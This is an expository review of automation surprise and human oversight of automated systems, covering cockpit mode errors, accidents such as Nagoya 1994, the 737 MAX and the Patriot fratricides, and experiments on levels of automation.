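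The pilots in that case made an error of omission by failing to intervene. On a simple device, the keystroke that does the harm also gives the user a natural moment to check the result, but an indirect change provides no such moment. Pilots don't watch the mode display continuously, and they have little need to during a long cruise. They look when they expect a change, so they are likely to miss one they didn't expect. The longer a machine works without new commands, the more changes it can make before its user has a reason to look, and the user may also have forgotten the entry that caused them.

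Sarter and Woods also studied this on the A320, whose automation had more autonomy and authority than the 737's. They gathered accounts of surprises from its pilots, then ran a full-mission simulation. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) found that mode errors and surprises still occurred, and that there appeared to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late or not at all. They suggested that the system's greater autonomy and more tightly linked parts might be responsible. That fits their earlier argument, but the A320 differs from the 737 in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that autonomy was the cause.

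The abandoned take-off meets all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise. The autothrottle moves the levers without a new command, the pilot believes they will stay where they were set by hand, and the only warning is a short code on a display. Woods and Sarter drew the conditions from recurring patterns in surveys, simulations and incidents, not from an experiment that varied each one separately, so their work doesn't show how much each contributes.

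### How crews find out

Observability is how easily a person can work out from the available displays what the automation is doing and will do. A cockpit can display every relevant fact and still have poor observability if those facts are scattered or easy to misread. In one aircraft that Sarter and Woods describe, the same window shows either a rate or an angle of descent. A rate of 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees, so the pilot has to check a separate label to know which one the automation will follow.

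Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered they had misunderstood the automation from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. By then the error has affected the flight, and little time may remain to correct it.

Reports from airline crews support this. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US database of voluntary safety reports and found 234 surprises from 2012. In 64 per cent, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Only ten were unexpected mode changes that had not yet affected the flight. Crews who spot a problem early may not bother to report it, so the true proportion of late discoveries is probably lower.

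Eye-tracking research offers one explanation. In 2001, Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens found that pilots typically spent less than 5 per cent of their time looking at the mode display, according to *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*. This is not necessarily carelessness, since Polson and Javaux, cited in the same paper, argue that pilots also confirm a change from other cues, including throttle movement and the aircraft's response. Those cues work well for a change the pilot has just commanded, but they arrive late for an unexpected one.

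Pilots may miss a mode change even when they look at the display. Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of the changes displayed, even though a green box briefly appeared around each new mode. Rosenkrans quotes this figure without giving the method or the number of pilots. He also mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered uncommanded changes to the vertical mode and displayed each one normally. Eleven of the twelve pilots strayed significantly from the intended path.

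### How often surprises happen

Pilots can miss a mode change without being surprised by what the aircraft does. A pilot who expects the aircraft to level off may, without harm, never read the label that shows the change. Surveys suggest that surprises are much less common than missed labels.

de Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, estimated from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots that each had about three surprises a year. The typical respondent flew 28 flights a month, so this works out at roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Surprises were more frequent among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state.

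The survey asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", paraphrasing definitions by Wiener, by Woods and Sarter, and by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997). De Boer and Dekker (2017) analyse the answers a second time in *Models of Automation Surprise* and report that 59 per cent of pilots who described a surprise did not trust the automation any less afterwards. They take this as evidence that surprises come from the complexity of the system and not from complacent pilots.

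De Boer and Dekker's evidence on causes is less clear. Pilots named a system malfunction in 63 per cent of the surprises, but the researchers reinterpret most of these answers as misunderstandings because aircraft systems are very reliable, without having checked individual cases. They also report that excessive trust made up only 12 per cent of the 315 reasons pilots gave. Pilots cited it in 38 of the 180 surprises, or 21 per cent, so complacency may matter more than the 12 per cent figure suggests.

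The survey of 145 pilots in Brazil, carried out in June 2021, asked more narrowly about confusion over the automation's mode. Respondents reported an average of 2.01 cases in the previous year, and a third reported none. The vertical path combined with speed was the part of the flight path that 89 per cent considered most prone to confusion, which matches the complaints about vertical navigation that Sarter and Woods had collected three decades earlier. Most respondents flew Boeing 737s, so the survey provides little evidence about other aircraft.

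| Source | What it counted | Frequency | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Boer and Dekker | Latest surprise described by each Dutch pilot | About 3 per pilot per year | The pilot 89%, an alerting system 7%, the other pilot 5% |
| *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* | Cases of mode confusion | 2.01 per pilot in the previous year | The pilot 81%, the other pilot 17%, an alerting system 1% |
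| Trippe and Mauro | 234 voluntary reports from 2012 | Not measurable from reports | The crew first in 78%, controllers first or at the same time in 20% |

Alerting systems caught few of these problems, perhaps because an aircraft that correctly follows a wrong instruction may give them nothing to detect. The high rates at which pilots noticed problems themselves offer limited reassurance, because surveys omit surprises that pilots never discovered or have since forgotten. In Trippe and Mauro's reports, controllers noticed 63 per cent of course deviations before the crew did.

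More than half of those surprises happened during arrival and approach, and only 13 per cent in the cruise. Pilots' errors in operating the automation led to two-thirds of the surprises whose origin Trippe and Mauro could identify. In about half of those cases, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Wiener had called this pattern "clumsy automation", in which the automation helps most when pilots have little to do and adds work when they are busiest.

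### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to have fewer modes, with simpler rules for moving between them. Sarter and Woods recommended this but recognised that it is hard, because different customers want different features and a mode that saves fuel in one situation may be useless in another. Rosenkrans reports that a typical airliner had about 25 modes by 2004, and that Boeing researchers had sketched a new system with only seven, covering everything from taxiing to landing. Its labels described what the aircraft would do, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", and a preview line showed the effect of a new target. Rosenkrans gives no test results for the design, so it illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that it works.

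Other remedies keep the modes but make the changes easier to notice. US guidance that accompanied a 2006 rule on flight guidance systems says the display should draw attention to a waiting mode when it becomes active, for example by boxing and flashing the label for ten seconds. Judging by Boeing's figure for missed changes, a box alone may do little. Sarter and Woods proposed using sound or touch as well, since a pilot's eyes are often busy. The guidance also suggests what engineers call "bark before bite", a sound when the autopilot is working unusually hard to compensate for something such as ice, so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects.

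Even a very noticeable label shows a change only after it has begun. Sarter and Woods therefore suggested displays that trace what the automation has done and project what it will do under its current settings. Trippe and Mauro make a similar case, because in many of the reports they studied, the automation had done exactly what the pilots had programmed, and typical displays did not clearly show what the program would make the aircraft do. With a display that projected this, the crew who left 31,000 feet in the computer might have seen before the descent that the aircraft would stay level. The projection can still be wrong, because the automation's next action also depends on events such as wind and new instructions from controllers.

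A machine could instead block actions that look mistaken. Sarter and Woods point out that it would need information about what the user intended and whether the action made sense in the circumstances. Without this, it would have to query almost every action, often at the worst moment. They also doubt that every action should wait for the whole team's consent, because that could undo much of the benefit of sharing the work.

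Designers can also look for confusing behaviour in an automated system before anyone flies it. A team from NASA and the manufacturer Rockwell Collins built a simplified mathematical model of a regional jet's flight guidance and used software to explore its possible combinations of modes. Rosenkrans reports that even a partial analysis revealed hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored and unexpected ways of entering unusual modes. This method can identify behaviour that might confuse pilots, but finding out whether it does requires studying pilots.

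In the Brazilian survey, 86 per cent of the measures pilots chose involved human performance, such as watching the mode display and calling out changes, and 14 per cent involved better equipment. Sarter and Woods also wanted more training, in which pilots would practise unusual situations instead of memorising more facts. Airlines have limited time for this. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn about the automation was "when to click it off". Trippe and Mauro's reports suggest that turning it off is often unnecessary. In 55 per cent of the cases where they could tell how the crew recovered, the pilots used automation.

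## Accidents, and machines that rightly act without asking

Most automation surprises end harmlessly. In the accidents below, an autopilot, a hidden flight-control function and an air-defence system each contributed to deaths by doing something the people in charge did not want. Other machines also act without consent and save lives, so acting without consent cannot fully explain these deaths.

### Nagoya, 1994

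On the evening of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, in good weather, with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing. The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot gripping the knob moves his fingers in the direction that triggers it. The aircraft entered go-around mode, added thrust and began to rise above its approach path.

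What happened next involved two surfaces at the tail. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the horizontal stabiliser. The stabiliser can also tilt as a whole, and it has much more effect on the aircraft for each degree of movement. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorders:

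1. Thirteen seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, probably to get back to the landing path. Go-around mode was still on, so the autopilots commanded a climb.
2. The first officer pushed the column forward to descend. The elevators followed his push, but over about 18 seconds the autopilots tilted the stabiliser almost to its nose-up limit. At first the two movements largely cancelled out.
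3. He apparently pressed the trim switch, which normally adjusts the stabiliser, three times. It does not work while an autopilot is engaged.
4. After 31 seconds he disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where they had left it. He told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."
5. Eight seconds later, an anti-stall function responded to the high angle of the wings by increasing thrust. With the stabiliser in that position, the extra thrust pushed the nose up further.
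6. The captain took over, tried to continue the landing, then gave up and added thrust. The nose rose to 52 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had triggered the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

The crew knew which mode they were in. The voice recorder shows that the captain noticed within about five seconds and mentioned the mode twice more, although Learmount, writing in *Flight International*, inferred the opposite from the crew's actions. They apparently did not know how to leave the mode. Pressing the button for landing mode had no effect until they had selected other modes for both the vertical and the lateral path.

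The pilots also had little chance of seeing what the stabiliser was doing, because the indicators showing its position were between the seats, outside their normal view and hard to notice in a dark cockpit. Airbus had originally designed a sound to accompany the stabiliser's movement in both manual and automatic flight. When British regulators asked for less of this noise during automatic landings, Airbus removed the sound whenever an autopilot was in command, including on this flight, where it might have alerted the crew.

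Learmount reports that pushing hard on the column would have disconnected the autopilot in its other modes. European certifiers had made an exception for go-around mode because they did not want a pilot to interfere with an automatic climb after a failed landing in fog. The same kind of conflict between pilot and autopilot had caused three serious incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed with more than 15 kilograms of force above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when its flight computers next needed repair. None of them needed repair before the crash. The commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of its dangerous state.

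### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Nagoya crew had engaged the autopilots that opposed them, but the crew of Lion Air flight 610 did not know that the function pushing their aircraft's nose down existed. Boeing had added this function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to the 737 MAX to make it handle like the previous model. It moved the stabiliser nose-down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

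That sensor was faulty on 29 October 2018. It was the system's only source of data, according to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation. The aircraft had shown similar problems on its previous flight, but the crew's log entry was incomplete and the fault remained.

The pilots' problems began before MCAS acted. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes how the captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft left the runway, falsely warning of a stall. The shaking and its noise continued throughout the flight. Other alerts showed that the left and right instruments gave different speeds and altitudes, but the pilots had to work out which side was right. When they retracted the flaps, which give the wings extra lift at low speed, they unknowingly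 armed MCAS.

The pilots could feel MCAS acting, but no display showed what was moving the stabiliser. Their usual response was to pull the column back, which on the 737 normally cuts off a motor that is driving the nose down. Boeing had disabled this cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back would therefore stop a faulty autopilot but not a faulty MCAS. Barshi and colleagues point out that a pilot who could not tell which system was responsible could not predict the result.

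The captain corrected the stabiliser with a thumb switch through 21 activations. He then handed control to the first officer, apparently without mentioning how often he had used the switch. The first officer corrected too little and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The flight had lasted about 13 minutes, but the crew had much less time to counter each activation. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* cites a simulator test in which two uncorrected activations made the column too heavy to move. It also says crews took about eight seconds to respond, and that Boeing had expected pulling on the column to be enough.

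Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its crew had supposedly been told about MCAS and the procedure for disabling it. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, they used the switches that cut off the stabiliser's motor, but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. Knowing about a function helps only if the way to stop it still works in the conditions the fault has created.

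The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots in both accidents did not respond as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed. Official guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew. An unexpected stabiliser movement is much harder to handle when the control column is also shaking and the airspeed readings conflict.

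### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator consents, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly.

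During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three people. The first jet was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) explains that the computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's identification system did not reply to the Patriot's signal, probably because of a power failure that the jet's crew could not see.

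The battery's crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, checked for an identification reply, received none and fired. They had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of what else was in the air. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but the army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. The machine raised the alarm and the crew chose to fire, but they based that decision on the machine's mistaken classification of the jet as a missile.

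After that shooting, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so a battery could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

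This was a mode error, because the order would have been safe in semi-automatic mode. It also shows how a safeguard can create a new way to fail, because standby turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. Once the missile was in the air, the only way to save the pilot was to abort the missile in flight.

The US military gave a different explanation. A news report in the AI Incident Database says investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for a missile. In Hawley's account, there was no missile, and the track did not come from the jet either. The difference matters for prevention because better aircraft identification would not necessarily remove a false track caused by interference.

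Patriot did well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force required batteries to get specific permission for every shot. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask.

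Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while those nine missiles arrived. If Patriot's computer had mistaken just one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced as many false alarms as real ones. Even when a classifier identifies almost every aircraft correctly, half of its alarms can still be false. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions. The problem persists, and in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet that its crew had identified as a cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

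### Acting at the last moment

A fighter pilot who blacks out in a tight turn cannot approve a recovery, so the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force introduced on the F-16 in 2014 acts without the pilot's approval. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and continually calculates the last moment when a standard escape manoeuvre would still work. If the pilot has not acted by then, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard, and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground. A conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

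The system waits because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. If it took over whenever they came near a hillside, it would interrupt their manoeuvres and they would want to switch it off. Its developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not impede" second and "avoid collisions" third. An intervention the pilot did not need counts as a nuisance, even if there really was terrain ahead. Waiting also makes the prediction more reliable, because an aircraft a few seconds from a mountain has few other paths it can take.

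The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In one case in 2016, a student in Arizona lost consciousness in a turn, and his F-16 dived towards the desert while his instructor repeatedly radioed him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Cases like this are persuasive, but a count of saves depends on someone judging that each aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and it doesn't show how often the system activates unnecessarily.

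Automatic emergency braking in cars has better statistics. It uses cameras, radar or both to detect an obstacle ahead, usually warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond in time. Cicchino (2017), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without warning and braking systems. Cars that only gave a warning ran into the vehicle in front 27 per cent less often than similar cars without the system, and cars that also braked did so 50 per cent less often. The difference roughly measures how much braking adds to warning, although the two groups included different models and drivers. In 2025 a partnership of carmakers and the US government again found a reduction of about half, using data on newer cars.

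These systems also brake when they should not. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason. A few drivers said this had caused a collision. Complaints can't establish how often false braking happens, since many drivers never report it and some may misjudge a correct activation. A rule the regulator issued in 2024 includes two tests for false braking. The car drives over a steel plate in the road in one and between two parked cars in the other, and the system may brake no more than slightly in either.

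### What separates the two groups

The fatal cases differ too much for a single rule to explain them all.

| System | What it responded to | Time to stop it | How a person could stop it | Did the person know about it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A300 autopilot at Nagoya | An accidental go-around command | Under 20 seconds before the stabiliser neared its limit | Disconnect it, then reset the stabiliser | Yes, but not how it would use the stabiliser |
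| MCAS | One faulty sensor | Seconds for each activation | Thumb switch each time, or cut off the motor | Lion Air crew no, Ethiopian crew supposedly yes |
| Patriot and the Tornado | A wrong classification and no identification reply | About a minute | Decline to fire | Yes, but not how it could misclassify aircraft |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | A false radar track | The missile's flight time | Abort the missile | Yes, but lost track of the mode |
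| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | A predicted impact with mapped terrain | A few seconds at most | Switch on the stick | Yes |
| Emergency braking | An obstacle close ahead | A few seconds at most | In many cars, steer or accelerate | Usually |

A shortage of time justifies acting without consent, but it does not make the action safe. The life-saving systems leave people less time than the people who fired on the Tornado had. They can do so because the person has already had the chance to act and waiting longer would make escape impossible. At Nagoya, the autopilot did not have to keep moving the stabiliser against the first officer's push. It could have disconnected and let him fly, as the later modification provided.

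When no one has time to check a machine's decision, safety depends heavily on what the machine senses. The F-16's system relies on its own position and a map of terrain that does not move. Patriot had to identify distant objects from their flight paths and the absence of a reply, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter does not reply either. MCAS had a more basic weakness, because it used only one sensor even though the aircraft had a second on its other side.

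The harm from a false alarm depends on the size of the action it triggers. An unnecessary pull-up interrupts a training flight for a few seconds. Unnecessary braking is more dangerous because another car may be close behind, which is why regulators test for it. An unnecessary missile launch can kill someone, and nobody can undo it. Each MCAS activation moved only one surface for a short time, but the system could activate again after every correction, and the movements added up if the crew did not fully reverse them. A limit on a single action gives little protection if the machine can repeat it indefinitely, and the same is true of an AI agent that retries a command each time it fails.

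An override helps most when it matches what people do under pressure. Drivers who disagree with their car's braking are likely to press the accelerator or turn the wheel anyway. Pushing the column at Nagoya was just as natural, but it made matters worse because the autopilot responded by moving the stabiliser further. The commission suggests that the crew's experience may have misled them, since A300 pilots could assist the autopilot by pressing on the column in another phase of flight, and the captain had also flown Boeing 747s.

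People also need to know how a function goes wrong, not just that it exists. Hawley (2007) found in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but that operators' training never covered it. He later concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. That fairly describes the Tornado case, where the crew had the authority to refuse but little reason to do so.

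### What accident records can support

The Nagoya crash prompted the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to review automation across the airline industry. Its 1996 report described 24 accidents and serious incidents in which automation, or its effect on pilots, played a significant part. Learmount lists the recurring problems: pilots were confused about modes, knew too little about how the automation worked, engaged the autopilot to recover from situations they did not understand, and were reluctant to switch it off.

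One of the cases was the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew entered what they thought was the code for a beacon on their approach. The computer's database assigned that code to a different beacon, so the autopilot turned the aircraft towards high ground, and the crew did not stop the turn in time. The review team wanted changes to design, training and regulation together, because it thought fixing one fault at a time would leave the underlying weaknesses in place.

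According to Rosenkrans, a working group of government and industry experts was formed in 2006 to update that review. The FAA published the group's findings in 2013. The group had studied 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports from pilots, and observers' records of more than 9,000 ordinary flights. Choosing and understanding autopilot modes was still a common source of trouble 17 years after the first review. The group also found weaknesses in flying by hand, and that pilots regularly dealt with equipment faults and other risks before they caused harm. The last finding came partly from observing ordinary flights, which accident files don't cover.

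The omission makes it easy to misread the numbers. Airbus aircraft appear in 13 of the 24 cases from 1996 and Boeing aircraft in six, but we can't tell from these counts which were safer without knowing how many flights each made and how the team chose its cases. Patriot's record shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Two of the 11 engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft. That rate of 18 per cent alarmed the army, and it is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust an order to fire. For a pilot about to take off, the relevant rate is two in 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,000.

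Most accidents also have several causes, so removing the automation might not have prevented them, and changing something else might have. The Japanese commission listed 12 factors at Nagoya, including the position of the go lever and poor coordination between the pilots. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists nine contributing factors. A British minister told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado (Hansard, 2004). A working transmitter would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, even with Patriot's software unchanged.

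Hindsight affects how investigators assign blame. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew who shot down the Tornado had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. In the F/A-18 case, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board knew that the track was false, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit a friendly jet.

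## Experiments on how much to automate

Accident reports cannot show how the same crew would have coped with less automation, but experimenters can compare how people perform at different levels of automation. Many have done so to test the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), that automating an industrial process may add to the problems of the person in charge instead of removing them.

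A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. They usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Monitoring an automated process does not maintain the skills needed to take control of it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who had only been monitoring might have become a novice again. The operator would also have to take over when something had already gone wrong and the job required more skill than usual.

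Operators also need to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine must act on much less information.

Watching an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a display for no more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a plant uses a computer because it makes faster and better decisions than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge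 whether they seem acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they rarely get to practise. She suggested that they take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. She thought that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use a method and pace they can follow, even if another method is more efficient.

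### Taking over after a failure

Researchers call these difficulties the out-of-the-loop problem. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four parts to it: people miss changes in the system, trust the computer too much, lose track of what is going on and forget how to do the job by hand. Losing track of what is going on is a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next.

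Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how people's awareness of a situation affects how they take over from automation. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to a decision, and then made it fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from working things out for themselves to passively taking in the system's output.

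This finding supports Bainbridge's argument about awareness, but not her argument about skill, which is about a much slower loss. It also encouraged the idea that a medium level of automation might be best because it would give people useful help while keeping them involved.

### Ten levels in one task

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared a wider range of levels. They divided control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, in ten combinations that differ from Sheridan and Verplank's levels. In "batch processing", for example, the person decides what to do and lines up the work, and the computer carries it out.

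Two years earlier, Kaber and Endsley had described what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for each one that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

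Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times, leaving the student to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen at three random moments and asked questions to measure situation awareness.

| Measure | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with in normal running | The computer helped only to carry out the student's choices | Lower when the student worked by hand, or when student and computer generated options together |
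| Boxes missed | The computer generated the options or helped to do so | The student worked by hand |
| Recovery after a failure | The student had been handling boxes one at a time | The student had been lining up boxes in advance |
| Understanding of the situation | The computer selected the option or helped to do so | The student selected the option alone |

No level of automation was best on every measure. Batch processing was among the best levels in normal operation but among the worst after a failure. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students lining up future boxes paid less attention to what was happening in the moment, including the failure.

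The results for awareness went against the simple version of the out-of-the-loop argument. Students understood the state of the task better when the computer made or shared the choice, and Endsley and Kaber also report a lower workload when the computer took over choosing. Kaber and Endsley attribute the better awareness to time, since students who had to choose for themselves had less of it to look at the boxes. Automation may therefore improve awareness when people have too much to do and reduce it when they have too little, as in Bainbridge's control room.

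Students performed worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Bainbridge had mentioned a similar result from 1980, in which operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then also had to check the computer's.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Other experiments gave conflicting results, and in 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 of them. They were testing what Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later called the "lumberjack effect" (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) explains the prediction that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

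The experiments in the meta-analysis covered very different tasks, so Onnasch and colleagues needed a common way to judge which of two systems was more automated. They used the four stages of gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation at the same stage, or if its automation extended to a later stage. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated, with fully manual work at the bottom.

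They then ranked the results for each system and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase. The table shows the average across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
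| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24, not statistically significant |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best-supported result. The results for the drawbacks are in the predicted direction but less certain. The method counts any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie, so it can miss real effects in small experiments, and it doesn't measure the size of an effect. The awareness figure mixes direct tests with indirect evidence, such as people following wrong advice. Those mistakes may reflect poor awareness, but they are also failures of performance.

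Onnasch and colleagues also examined where increasing automation does the most harm. Six experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects or carries out an action. In these experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and manual performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. They concluded that choosing actions themselves helps people stay aware enough to take over.

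The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks from the figure. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed by hand after a failure, and the same three researchers (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch) ran both. The average for the other seven experiments that measured it is only about −0.17. Onnasch and colleagues also identified this boundary after seeing the results. The harm to performance could plausibly increase there, but researchers still need to test this in new experiments.

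The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the idea that a medium level of automation is best. Onnasch and colleagues found no threshold below which automation brought its benefits without its drawbacks. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it would be a serious concern if people took over from the automation poorly.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

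Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in 2018 that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They argued that results from tasks a student can learn in a few hours may not apply to professionals in complex workplaces. Of the four, an experiment with airline pilots found the expected benefit in normal running. The meta-analysis recorded no effect on any measure in the experiment with air traffic controllers. In the two with military personnel, it recorded no benefit in normal running and no loss of awareness.

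A nonsignificant result can mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. In a reply to the critics some years later, Endsley noted that one of the military experiments had only six participants and the other had three at each level of automation. She also reported that the twenty air traffic controllers had performed significantly better with their aid in normal situations, a benefit missing from the meta-analysis. They did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without one, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

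Jamieson and Skraaning also presented evidence from nuclear control-room simulators in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), which re-examined four earlier studies. In one, at the French electricity company EDF, computerised procedures made normal work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or how people handled failures. The experiment was a weak test of professional crews, because participants worked individually and did not have to use the system. The paper describes the participants as mostly engineers in one passage and as licensed operators in another.

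In another of the four studies, three experts had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by counting and timing what the automatic devices and the operators did. Depending on the formula they used, they could justify almost any classification. This is another reason to apply levels to single steps rather than to a whole plant.

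*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) was their most direct challenge to the lumberjack effect. Eight licensed crews worked in a full nuclear plant simulator, following procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a valve failed to close. The crews' measured awareness increased with automation, and the expected effects on workload and handling the failure did not appear.

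Wickens and colleagues' most important objection is that the procedure system never failed. A more automated aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails or gives wrong advice. Endsley disagreed because she thought the valve failure was representative of many real automation failures. The valve failure does at least resemble the Lion Air accident, where a faulty sensor gave wrong data to a function that was otherwise working as designed.

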